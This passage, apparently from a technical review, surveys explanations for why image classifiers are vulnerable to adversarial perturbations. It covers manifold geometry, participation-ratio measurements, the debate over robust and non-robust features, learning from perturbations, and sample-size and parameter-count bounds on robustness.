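The perturbations lie mostly off the manifold, but so do random vectors, because most directions are off the manifold. The perturbations were more perpendicular to the manifold than random vectors only on CIFAR-10, and only slightly. The networks therefore don't seem to have developed the unusually steep gradients perpendicular to the manifold that the model predicts. Their sensitivity is spread almost evenly over all directions. This still supports the weaker claim that training leaves networks sensitive to uninformative directions, since a network that relied only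 on how images vary would have nearly all its sensitivity along the manifold.

The approximate manifold is also very coarse compared with the size of the attacks. On CIFAR-10, the autoencoder's reconstructions were an average ℓ2 distance of 7.88 from the original images, but perturbations of about 0.3 were enough to fool the classifier. For ImageNet, the distances were 38.8 and about 0.15. A direction that runs along the manifold at the reconstruction may therefore not do so at the image itself. Shamir and colleagues acknowledged that they had not explained why adversarial examples transfer between networks, although they hoped that the shared shape of the manifold would help explain it.

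### Adversarial examples on the manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, built a dataset with a known manifold so that they could measure distances from it exactly. It contained the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. After an ordinary PGD attack, they searched all transformations of the same letter in the same font for the image closest to the adversarial one. This was nearly always the original image, so the perturbations had left the manifold almost at right angles. Again, most random perturbations would do so too, since the transformations have only six degrees of freedom.

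They then attacked the classifier without leaving the manifold. Let z be the numbers that describe an image, such as its rotation and scale, and let dec(z) be the image that they produce. The attacker perturbs the description instead of the pixels:

max_{‖ζ‖ ≤ η} L(f(dec(z + ζ)), y)

where f is the classifier. For handwritten characters, clothing and faces, where nobody knows the true manifold, Stutz and colleagues trained an image generator for each class to act as the decoder. The attack succeeded on every dataset, although such examples were much harder to find than ordinary ones. The changes were meaningful to a person. One removed the tail of an 8 and another the collar of a pullover. Because the generators are imperfect, some of the images may have been slightly off the true manifold.

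Salvatore and colleagues cite this result as a reason why leaving the manifold can't be the full explanation. However, when Stutz and colleagues increased the number of training images from 250 to 40,000, the test error fell and attacks along the manifold succeeded less often, while ordinary attacks succeeded about as often as before. They concluded that adversarial examples on the manifold are generalisation errors, which more data can reduce. We should expect ordinary attacks to keep working despite the extra data if natural images constrain the network along the manifold but not across it.

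### The region that a network assigns to a class

Salvatore and colleagues turned from the manifold of natural images to the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for class c and define it as

{ x ∈ [0,1]^D : p(c | x) > p₀ }

where D is the number of input values and the threshold p₀ is usually 0.9. To sample from it, they start from an image of uniform random noise and repeat

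x ← clip( x + α∇ₓ log p(c | x) )

where α is the step size and clipping keeps every value between 0 and 1. They stop as soon as the probability exceeds the threshold, and collect up to a million such images.

Their main measure of dimension is the participation ratio. If λ₁, …, λ_D are the variances of the samples along their principal directions, then

d_PR = (Σλ_j)² / Σλ_j²

Three directions with variances 1, 1 and 0 give a participation ratio of 2, while two directions with variances 9 and 1 give about 1.2. The paper also uses a nearest-neighbour estimate, which infers the dimension from how much farther each sample's second-nearest neighbour is than its nearest. In high-dimensional regions, this estimate is only a lower bound, because an accurate one would need far too many samples.

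| Set of images | Input values | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural CIFAR-10 images of one class | 3,072 | about 10 | about 20 |
| Standard WideResNet-28-10, one class | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks, average over classes | 3,072 | about 250 | about 150 |
| Natural ImageNet images of one class | 150,528 | about 20 | not measured |
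| Standard ResNet-50, one ImageNet class | 150,528 | over 130,000 | not measured |

Salvatore and colleagues argue that networks assign exponentially more inputs to a class than people would, because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. If the "cat" region fills nearly all of input space, every picture of a dog must be close to it. They predicted that networks with lower-dimensional regions would be more robust and that their regions would be farther from a random starting point. Both predictions held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks. The squared distance from noise to the region rose from near zero for standard networks to about 600 for those with the lowest-dimensional regions. In a few classes of the most robust networks, the samples looked like the right animal. One network with 71% robust accuracy produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer from regions with participation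 ratios of 140, 133 and 80.

They found similar regions in CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. CLIP scores how well an image matches a caption, and they defined a caption's region as all images that score at least 0.6 with it. At 32 × 32 pixels, the participation ratio was 2,650 for "a photo of a cat" and 2,652 for "a photo of a truck". At CLIP's normal resolution it was above 135,000, compared with about 20 for natural photographs, and a caption of random letters gave about the same figure as a meaningful one. However, photographs of cats typically score only about 0.3 with a simple cat caption, so the threshold excludes most of them, and the region isn't a good guide to which images CLIP would normally label as cats.

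### Distance to an ellipsoid

To show how dimension could affect distance, Salvatore and colleagues replaced the region with a d-dimensional ellipsoid that has no thickness in the other D − d directions. They chose its centre x̄ and an outside point x at random in the unit cube. Each coordinate of x and of x̄ has variance 1/12, so each coordinate of their difference has variance 1/6. The expected squared distance from x to the ellipsoid is then approximately

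(D − d)/6 + max{ 0, √(d/6) − R }²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term is the distance across the missing directions, and the second is the distance left to cover within the ellipsoid's own directions.

For D = 3,072, the squared distance is about 500 when d is small. At full dimension, it drops to about 50 in their simulation, where the radii range from 6 to 30. The formula gives only about 11 for these radii because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere. But a squared distance of 50 is still an ℓ2 distance of about 7, four times the longest perturbation that the usual CIFAR-10 budget allows. So even at full dimension, the region in this simplified model is too far away to explain real adversarial examples.

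### What the participation ratio measures

A deeper problem with the thin ellipsoid comparison is that the region of images with a "cat" probability above 0.9 has all 3,072 dimensions in the ordinary geometric sense, in both robust and standard networks. A network's probabilities change continuously with the image, so if an image has a "cat" probability of 0.95, all images close enough to it have one above 0.9. The region therefore contains a small ball around each of its points, except for any part of the ball that falls outside the cube.

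The participation ratio instead measures how evenly the samples spread across directions, regardless of their scale. A tiny ball that fills almost none of the cube has a ratio of 3,072. A cloud with variance 1,000 in ten directions and variance 1 in the other 3,062 has a ratio of only 17, although it extends in every direction. We therefore can't infer the region's volume, or how close it is to a typical image, from the ratio alone.

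The participation ratio also depends heavily on where the search starts. Uniform noise varies equally in every direction, so even without a network, a million noise images have a participation ratio of about 3,063, or about 131,000 for images of ImageNet size. Salvatore and colleagues report almost exactly these values for standard networks. A standard network needs only a tiny change to the noise before it classifies it as a cat with high confidence, so the final samples are nearly the same as the starting noise. In a robust network, the search has to go much farther and adds similar patterns to many samples, which lowers the ratio. The link between participation ratio and distance is therefore partly a result of the method.

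Salvatore and colleagues repeated the search for the "truck" class, starting from natural images instead of noise. The distances were slightly shorter than those from noise and closely correlated with them, which supports using noise to compare distances. They did not report participation ratios for this experiment. For a standard network, the samples would stay very close to the original photographs, so the ratio should be near that of natural images, perhaps 10 or 20. The same region would then appear to have either 3,060 dimensions or very few, depending on the starting images. The noise experiment does show that a tiny change to almost any noise image can make a standard network confident of any class.

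An earlier study, which shares two authors with the 2026 one, measured dimension differently and found a different trend. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) took random flat slices through input space, each containing an image of another class, and searched each slice for a point that the network assigned to the target class with 50% probability. The larger the target region looks from the starting image, the fewer dimensions a slice needs to hit it. They subtracted the number of dimensions needed from 3,072, the total number of input dimensions, and again obtained dimensions above 3,000 for a standard CIFAR-10 network. But networks with higher-dimensional regions were more resistant to Gaussian noise and common image corruptions. Fort and colleagues did not test adversarial attacks, so their results don't directly contradict the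 2026 study's, but they show that lower dimension doesn't always mean greater robustness.

### Does lower dimension cause robustness?

The 18 networks differ in architecture, training data and training method, and none was trained specifically to reduce the participation ratio. Adversarial training makes a network's output change more slowly as the image changes. That alone would both raise robust accuracy and lengthen the search from noise, so the two could be correlated even if dimension had no effect on robustness.

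The fixed 90% threshold also selects inputs with ordinary confidence for a standard network but unusually high confidence for a robust one. Standard networks often give correctly classified CIFAR-10 images a probability of 95% or more, while robust networks typically give them only 60% to 70%. Matching the threshold to each network's usual confidence would make the comparison fairer.

A network can be considerably robust without a low participation ratio. One of the 18 networks, trained with the fast method of Wong, Rice and Kolter, has a robust accuracy of 43%, yet its participation ratios range from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. A lower ratio also doesn't mean that the region is shaped like the natural data. Even in the most robust networks, the main directions in which the samples vary match those of natural images only slightly better than chance.

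A causal test would have to change the shape of these regions directly and then attack the network. Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, tried something related in the hidden layers. They trained a network one layer at a time, with a penalty that controlled the distance between classes relative to the spread within each class. It stayed more accurate under attack than a normally trained network, and its hidden values became concentrated in fewer directions from layer to layer. But their main tests used only FGSM and random noise, not a stronger iterative attack.

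## Are adversarial perturbations patterns that really predict the label?

The tilting and manifold accounts attribute networks' fragility to directions that carry no information about the class. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many of these directions do help predict it. They proposed that photographs contain faint patterns that people overlook but that predict the label, even on new images. In their view, ordinary training rewards a network for using any such pattern, which leaves it vulnerable to an attacker who reverses the pattern with a small perturbation.

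### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the animal looks, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ  for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation for each image:

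E[ min_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ  for some γ > 0

A useful non-robust feature helps predict the label on clean images but misleads the network under attack. Which features count as non-robust depends on the norm and the perturbation budget, which people choose. Ilyas and colleagues therefore call adversarial examples a human phenomenon. Training a network only for accuracy does not favor the features that people use over other features that predict the label.

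For linear features the second quantity has a simple form, which Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, derived in one of several replies that the online journal Distill published. If f(x) = a·x/s, where s is the standard deviation of a·x, then

robust usefulness = E[ y · f(x) ] − ε‖a‖*/s

Here ‖a‖* is the sum of the absolute weights for an ℓ∞ budget, and their Euclidean length for an ℓ2 budget. The subtracted term measures fragility, and is large when a feature has large weights but varies little on natural data.

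### Many weak features against one strong one

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses an artificial problem to show how fragile features can dominate a classifier. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label y 95% of the time and −y otherwise, and d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is about 3/√d.

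With d = 10,000, η is 0.03, and the sign of any single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy should therefore rely mostly on the weak features. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η = 0.06 can shift every weak feature's mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, after which the average is wrong 99.87% of the time. Goh's formula gives these values for the same example:

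| Feature | Usefulness | Fragility | Robust usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strong feature | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.84 |
| One weak feature | 0.03 | 0.06 | −0.03 |
| Average of all weak features | 0.95 | 1.90 | −0.95 |

No classifier can avoid the trade-off between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack in this problem. After the attack, an input whose strong feature is correct looks exactly like a clean input from the other class whose strong feature is wrong. Such clean inputs make up 5% of the data, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can misclassify at most a fifth of them. On the rest, it follows the weak features over the strong one, and it does the same when an attacker has changed the weak features. Under attack, it therefore gets at most a fifth of the other 95% right, which is 19% of the data. Making its errors on other clean inputs would raise its accuracy under attack by less.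 A classifier with 96% clean accuracy can reach at most 76% under attack, and one that uses only the strong feature gets 95% with or without the attack.

Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar pattern in linear classifiers for MNIST. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that correlated weakly with the label, while adversarial training gave those pixels no weight. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on only the most correlated pixels was robust, and adding more pixels made it more accurate but less robust. In the toy problem, however, the trade-off follows from the assumption that the robust feature matches the label only 95% of the time. Nobody has shown that the robust features of photographs are limited in this way.

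Ilyas and colleagues analysed a related problem in which each class is a bell-shaped cloud, with means μ and −μ and a shared covariance matrix Σ. The most accurate classifier uses the sign of x·Σ⁻¹μ, so it gives more weight to directions with little variance. Suppose that μ = (1, 0.2) and that the variances are 1 and 0.01. The weights are then 1 and 20, and the accuracy is 98.7%, but the centre of each cloud lies only 0.25 from the decision boundary. In a slightly relaxed version of the problem, adversarial training learns the same means but replaces Σ with

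Σ_r = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √( (1/λ)Σ + ¼Σ² )

where I is the identity matrix and λ tends to shrink as the perturbation budget grows. With λ = 4, the two weights become nearly equal, at 0.69 and 0.66. The distance from the centre to the boundary rises to 0.86, and the accuracy drops to about 88%.

In the tilting account, adversarial examples arise from directions like the second one in this example, along which natural data hardly vary. Here, however, the small variation along the second direction predicts the class better than the first direction does, with 97.7% accuracy against 84.1%.

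### What the definition fails to separate

Goh looked for useful non-robust features in CIFAR-10 pictures of trucks and frogs, treating each main direction of variation as a feature. Directions that capture fine detail were less robust but also less useful, and no single direction was clearly both useful and non-robust. Goh could construct a useful non-robust feature by adding together many non-robust, weakly useful directions, as in the toy problem, or by mixing one robust, useful feature with one non-robust, useless feature.

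The second construction is a difficult case for the definition. In the earlier two-dimensional example of a tilted boundary, the classifier used the score x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ was the label itself and x₂ was unrelated to it and stayed within 0.01 of zero. The score's usefulness is nearly 1, and a perturbation with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 can lower that usefulness by about 1.1, making it negative. The score therefore counts as a useful non-robust feature, even though its fragile part, 10x₂, does not predict the label. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, went further and called the definition vacuous, because under it every data distribution has non-robust features.

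Ilyas and colleagues accepted that their definition allows such mixtures, and agreed that finding a better definition was an important problem. But they argued that their experiments rule out the mixtures as a full explanation. The case for predictive non-robust features therefore depends on those experiments.

### A training set without non-robust features

If non-robust features cause fragility, removing them from the training images should make an ordinarily trained network more robust. Nobody can edit such features out of a photograph directly, so Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network as a filter:

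1. Train a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 adversarially, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Let g(x) be the values in its last hidden layer for an image x.
2. For each training image x with label y, pick another training image at random as a starting point.
3. Change the starting image over 1,000 gradient steps so that its hidden values come close to g(x).
4. Store the result with the label y.
5. Train a new network on the stored images in the ordinary way, and test it on the original test set.

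The starting image is unrelated to y, so whatever remains of it should not help predict the label. Only the features the robust network uses should help. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with a standard network as the filter.

| Training images | Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Accuracy at ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
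| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Filtered by the robust network | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Filtered by the standard network | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the images raised accuracy at the smaller budget from 4% to 48%, which suggests that fragility depends on the data as well as the training method. Starting from random noise instead of another photograph gave 48.27% accuracy at that budget, and attacks of up to 2,500 steps did not lower it.

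Still, the new network was much less robust than the network used as the filter. Part of the loss comes from testing on ordinary images instead of filtered ones. Under attack, the network trained on images made from noise kept 77.33% accuracy on its own training images and 62.49% on filtered test images, but only 48.27% on ordinary test images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with the stronger AutoAttack and measured 18.93% accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, close to the original 21.85%. Against ℓ∞ perturbations of 4/255, one of their networks kept only 12.37%. They concluded that filtering the data can't replace adversarial training.

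The experiment also resembles distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. The filtered images were optimised against a robust network, so a new network trained on them may learn to copy the robust network's behaviour. Ilyas and colleagues obtained the same results with different architectures, which shows that the images don't simply encode the robust network's weights. However, a network with a different architecture can still learn a similar function.

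### Training on images with the wrong labels

The second experiment tests whether non-robust features alone can teach a network to classify photographs. Its procedure is as follows:

1. Train a standard network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, choose a target class t, either at random or as the next class in the list. In the next-class version, birds get the target "cat" and cats get the target "deer".
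3. Use 100 steps of PGD, within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, to make the network classify the image as t.
4. Replace the image's true label with t.
5. Train a new network from scratch on these images alone, and test it on clean images with their true labels.

Ilyas and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's animal classes into nine larger ones.

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
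|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, next-class labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

To a person, every label in the next-class training set is wrong. Images labelled "cat" show birds, and images of cats are labelled "deer". Somebody who learned the classes from these pictures would call every bird a cat and score 0% on the test. The network still classified 43.7% of clean images correctly, when guessing would give 10%. It had never seen a cat with the right label, so it could only have learned to recognise cats from the perturbations the attack added to pictures of birds.

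The network could have learned an easier rule. In the next-class version, the visible animal predicts the training label perfectly. A network that had learned only this rule would give each clean test image the next class in the list, but the new network did so for only 16.2% of them. Ilyas and colleagues also made the perturbations with a robust network instead, which seldom changes its prediction under perturbations of this size. A new network trained on the resulting images did learn the visible rule, giving 65.5% of test images the next-class label and 5.8% the true one.

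The random version gives higher accuracy because the visible animal no longer predicts a wrong label, but it is weaker evidence. An attack may also shift the robust features slightly towards the target class, and with random labels nothing offsets that shift. Ilyas and colleagues note Goh's finding that this leakage can account for a small amount of the accuracy. In the next-class version, the robust features strongly indicate the wrong label, so a slight shift can't explain the result.

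Networks can learn from perturbations in many settings, but how strongly the perturbations outweigh the visible content depends on the setup, and they don't always outweigh it. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, repeated the next-class version with a different network and reached 42.8% on CIFAR-10 with ℓ2 perturbations and 51.5% with ℓ∞ ones. On MNIST the figures were 38.4% and 10.3%. In Nakkiran's CIFAR-10 version, with ten attack steps and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the new network gave 23.7% of the test images their true label and 40.4% the next-class label.

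Nakkiran also pointed out a security risk. Shifting every label in the experiment by one class gives the images their correct labels, but their imperceptible perturbations still point to another class. Such images could be used to attack a network through its training data. Based on the original figures, a network trained on them would give clean images a systematically shifted label 43.7% of the time.

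### Transfer, and perturbations that teach nothing

If predictive non-robust features are properties of the data, networks trained separately on the same kind of data should learn many of the same ones. A perturbation that reverses those shared features will fool all of the networks. In the toy problem of Tsipras and colleagues, for example, every accurate classifier has to use the weak features, so an attack that shifts those features works on any accurate classifier.

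Ilyas and colleagues tested this explanation on five architectures. They trained each one on the next-class images made with a ResNet-50, then measured how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled a normally trained network of the same architecture. The architectures that learned more from the perturbations were also fooled more often. Five architectures are a small sample, and they may differ in other ways that affect both results.

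Nakkiran supplied a sharper test by designing perturbations that don't transfer. The attack minimises

L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(f_i, x, y)

where f is the network under attack, t is the target class, y is the true class, and f₁ to f₁₀ are ten other networks trained for the same task. The first term makes f choose the target class, while the second keeps the other ten networks correct. The resulting examples fooled f more than 98% of the time but almost never fooled a freshly trained eleventh network. Nakkiran then used them for the next-class experiment, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 or an ℓ2 budget of 2.5.

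| Attack | Success on a new network | Test accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, next-class labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

A network trained on images with the new perturbations learned nothing useful about the target classes. Nakkiran called these perturbations "bugs", meaning quirks of one network that reflect no pattern in the data. Nakkiran argued that ordinary PGD finds features, but that bugs are also abundant.

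The second term of Nakkiran's loss may not only remove features of the target class, though, but also add real features of the true class to some perturbations, because the loss falls when the attack strengthens whatever the ten networks use to recognise the true class. Those added features would also push the new network towards the next-class labels.

A second example in the same reply has no fragile direction that predicts the label. The images are entirely black or entirely white, with a little noise in each pixel and wrong labels on 10% of them. With pixel values from −1 to 1, a simple linear classifier can withstand ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.9. A ResNet-18 was trained on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels. A perturbation of 0.01 then changed its prediction on almost every test image. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, so the fragility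 came from fitting the wrong labels. This agrees with Tanay and Griffin's finding that overfitting can tilt a linear boundary.

Ilyas and colleagues answered that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. As long as some do, fixing the bugs will not make networks robust. They also said the new perturbations supported their account of transfer, because those that failed to transfer were also the ones from which a network could not learn to classify ordinary images. To the suggestion that PGD only leaks a little information about the target class, they replied that their new network had relied more on the perturbations than on the visible animals, by 43.7% to 16.2%. That reply is weaker for ℓ∞ attacks, where Nakkiran's own PGD figures show a network relying more on the visible animals.

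### Why a network can learn from perturbations

Kumano and colleagues explained the result mathematically for two classes and a network with one hidden layer, whose training images are nearly perpendicular to one another. After long training, such a network makes the same decisions as the linear score

f(z) = Σ_n λ_n y_n (x_n · z)

where z is the image to classify, x_n and y_n are the training images and labels, and every λ_n is positive. The gradient of this score is the sum of the training images, with one class added and the other subtracted. A perturbation of length ε towards the label t is therefore

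ε t · Σ_n λ_n y_n x_n / ‖Σ_n λ_n y_n x_n‖

It may look like noise, but it contains a trace of every training image. If a second network learns from the perturbed images with target labels t_n, its decisions follow the score

Σ_n λ′_n t_n (x_n · z) / Σ_n λ′_n  +  ε f(z) / ‖Σ_n λ_n y_n x_n‖

where the λ′_n are the second network's own positive weights. The first part comes from the mislabelled pictures and the second from the perturbations. When the target labels are random, the pictures' contributions largely cancel. The perturbations' contributions all add up, because each perturbation points towards the label that goes with it. For a test image that correlates weakly with all N training images, the first part is at most of order d/N and the second is of order d/√N, where d is the number of input values. With enough images, the second network therefore agrees with the first.

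This proof requires perturbations much shorter than those in practical attacks, and its main result covers random labels, not the more surprising next-class version. In *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024) removed the condition on the images and allowed perturbations of any size. The perturbation is again close to a weighted sum of the training images, with more weight on similar images. Their proof requires a very wide network, whose number of hidden units grows at least as the square of d. They acknowledge that a theory of such shallow networks covers only low-level patterns, whereas deep networks also use more abstract ones.

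In the first of these papers, Kumano and colleagues trained a network on images of pure noise with random labels, so there was no real pattern to find and the network could only memorise. They then perturbed fresh noise images towards random target labels and trained a second network on those. With 10,000 pixels and 10,000 perturbed images, the second network gave 99% of the original noise images the label that the first network had memorised, though it had never seen them. Without the perturbations, the figure was 50%.

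Perturbations can pass on whatever a network has learned, whether it is a general pattern or a list of memorised answers. The relabelling experiment proves that the perturbations carry general information, because the new network classifies photographs that neither network saw in training. Standard perturbations are therefore unlikely to be meaningless noise. But the experiment doesn't prove that the information lies in a separate set of faint patterns that people can't see. In Kumano and colleagues' theory, the information is a diluted mixture of the training images, which also contain the patterns that people do see. The experiment also doesn't show why a network is so sensitive to this information. The cause could be its training or the way it packs features into its neurons.

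*Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks* (2023) proves that a linear classifier can sort perturbations by label even when they come from a two-layer network that has learned almost nothing, with weights at or near their random starting values. In experiments, a linear classifier trained on the perturbations of training images also worked on those of test images. Similarity between perturbations with the same label is therefore not evidence of predictive features in photographs; the important evidence is instead the accuracy on clean images.

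Shamir and colleagues offered a geometric explanation for that accuracy, using their model, in which natural images lie on a flat sheet. Suppose the first network separates cats from guacamole with a boundary that passes a distance ε below the cats and ε above the guacamole. The attack moves every cat down by 2ε and every guacamole up by 2ε, then swaps their labels. The moved images form a warped sheet. If the second network's boundary first moves close to that sheet and then forms shallow dimples to separate the classes, it ends up ε above the lowered cats and ε below the raised guacamole. This is the first network's boundary, so the second network also classifies clean images correctly.

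In this model, an image's height above or below the sheet doesn't predict the class of a natural image, so the account doesn't require non-robust features. But it depends heavily on the clinging phase. A flat boundary along the original sheet would separate the moved images by a wider margin, 2ε from each, and would be useless on clean images.

### Features that help only when labels are present

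Li and colleagues questioned whether non-robust features are really useful. They argued that a useful feature should help under different kinds of training, as shapes and textures do. They used robust and standard networks to build filtered versions of CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, as in the first experiment of Ilyas and colleagues. They trained new networks on these datasets with labels and with three methods that learn from images without labels. Contrastive learning matches altered copies of the same image, masked image modelling fills in hidden patches, and diffusion models remove added noise. They then trained a linear classifier on the features each network had learned and tested it on natural images.

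For three of the four methods, the table shows the resulting accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet as a share of the accuracy after the same kind of training on natural images.

| Training method | Robust features | Non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised (with labels) | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Contrastive | 0.775 | 0.074 |
| Diffusion | 0.861 | 0.141 |

On CIFAR-10, the worst figures across the four methods were 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust features. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training.

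The filtering procedure may explain part of this gap. An image filtered by a standard network still looks mostly like its random starting image, and only a faint change connects it to its label. A method trained without labels is likely to learn the visible picture rather than that faint change. The result is therefore compatible with Ilyas and colleagues' definition of usefulness as correlation with a label. It counts against a stronger reading, in which non-robust features are as informative about an image's content as the features people use.

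Li and colleagues' transfer results also narrow the original explanation. Adversarial examples transferred well between supervised networks with different architectures, including ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception-V3, but poorly between a supervised and a contrastive ResNet-50 trained on the same images. Training on the same data is therefore not enough to give two networks the same weaknesses, and the training objective strongly affects which fragile features a network learns.

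## Does ordinary training choose fragile networks when robust ones exist?

A network may be fragile because it had too few training images, because it has too few weights, or because training produced fragile weights when robust ones were available. Only the last explanation is specific to ordinary training, since a shortage of images or weights would limit any training method. Results on CIFAR-10 suggest that it is at least part of the cause. With the same 50,000 training images, ordinary training gives a wide network a robust accuracy of 0%, while adversarial training gives a network of similar size about 44%. Too few images or weights could still explain why robust accuracy after adversarial training is so far below clean accuracy.

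### Too few training images

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved that learning a robust classifier can take many more examples than learning an accurate one. In their main model, an input with label y = ±1 is yθ plus Gaussian noise, where θ is a fixed vector of d values with Euclidean length √d. If the standard deviation of the noise in each value is at most a constant times d^(1/4), a linear classifier can classify 99% of new inputs correctly after a single training example, using that example multiplied by its label as its weights.

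Suppose d = 10,000, every entry of θ is 1 or −1, and σ = 6. The score for the correct class then averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 3,650, so the error is 0.3%. But the weights contain the training example's noise, which raises their average size from 1 to 4.85. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 can therefore lower the score by about 12,100, which raises the error to about 72%. If the weights are the average of ten examples, much of the noise cancels. The attack then lowers the score by only 4,300, and the error stays below 0.001%.

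Averaging gives a robust classifier once the number of examples reaches a constant times ε²√d, for budgets ε up to 1/4. With fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, any learning algorithm has an expected error under attack close to one half or higher, which is little or no better than giving every input the same label. For a fixed budget, the number of examples needed for robustness therefore grows roughly with √d, while one example is still enough for accuracy. The proof of the lower limit uses only one perturbation per class, so the attacker doesn't need to know the classifier.

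The result depends heavily on the noise being Gaussian. In a second model, every input value is +1 or −1 and agrees with the pattern of its class slightly more than half the time. One training example is again enough for accuracy, and linear classifiers need many more for robustness. But a classifier that first rounds each value to +1 or −1 undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, so it needs no extra examples. MNIST pixels are mostly black or white, and a similar rounding step gave networks nearly the best MNIST robustness known at the time for ε = 0.1. Rounding offers no similar benefit for colour photographs.

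On CIFAR-10, Schmidt and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network fitted its training images almost perfectly even under attack but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly, which suggests a shortage of data. According to Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, the additional images need not have labels. They split the robust error into a part that measures whether predictions change under perturbation and a part that measures whether they are correct, and only the second requires labels. However, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) describes cases in which more data makes adversarially trained models less accurate on clean inputs.

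### Too few weights

A function's Lipschitz constant is the fastest rate at which its output changes with distance, so a small one guarantees that short perturbations have little effect. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a model with p weights can fit n noisy examples of d values each only if its Lipschitz constant L is at least about

L ≥ √(nd/p)

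up to constant and logarithmic factors. Fitting n examples usually takes about n weights, but fitting them smoothly takes about nd.

The proof relies on concentration of measure. Suppose each label is +1 or −1, chosen by a coin toss. In high dimensions, a function with a small Lipschitz constant is nearly constant over almost all inputs, so it can't be close to +1 on many inputs and close to −1 on many others. The probability that a function chosen before the labels are drawn fits all n of them is therefore at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p weights can represent about exp(p) noticeably different functions, ignoring logarithmic factors. For there to be a reasonable chance that at least one of them fits the labels, p must be at least about nd/L².

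For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, n is 50,000 and d is 3,072, so nd is about 154 million. Ignoring the unknown constants, a model with 50,000 weights would have a Lipschitz constant of at least 55. The minimum falls to about 10 with 1.5 million weights and to about 1 with 154 million. Inputs in the theorem have a length of about 1, so a constant of 10 allows the output to go from +1 to −1 over a distance of 0.2.

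Because photographs vary in relatively few ways, Bubeck and Sellke replaced d with a smaller "effective" dimension. For MNIST, they guessed that it lies between 15 and 150, which puts nd between about 1 and 10 million. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 weights and reached 95% at about 3 million. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke predicted that robust networks need 10 to 100 billion weights, while robust networks at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. They called these comparisons highly speculative, and the ImageNet figure is especially uncertain. They assumed 14 million images, the size of the full collection, but the usual thousand-class training set has only about 1.3 million. They also assumed an effective dimension in the thousands, although they cite an estimate of about 40. Even with 14 million images, a dimension of 40 would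 reduce the requirement to about 560 million weights, within the range of existing networks.

The theorem applies to networks of any depth, but it has several conditions:

- The labels contain noise, and the model fits the training data more closely than the noise should allow. Stopping training early could avoid the law altogether.
- The inputs come from a distribution with strong concentration, such as a Gaussian, or from a mixture of such distributions.
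- The weights are not extremely large. Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks with huge weights that break the law.

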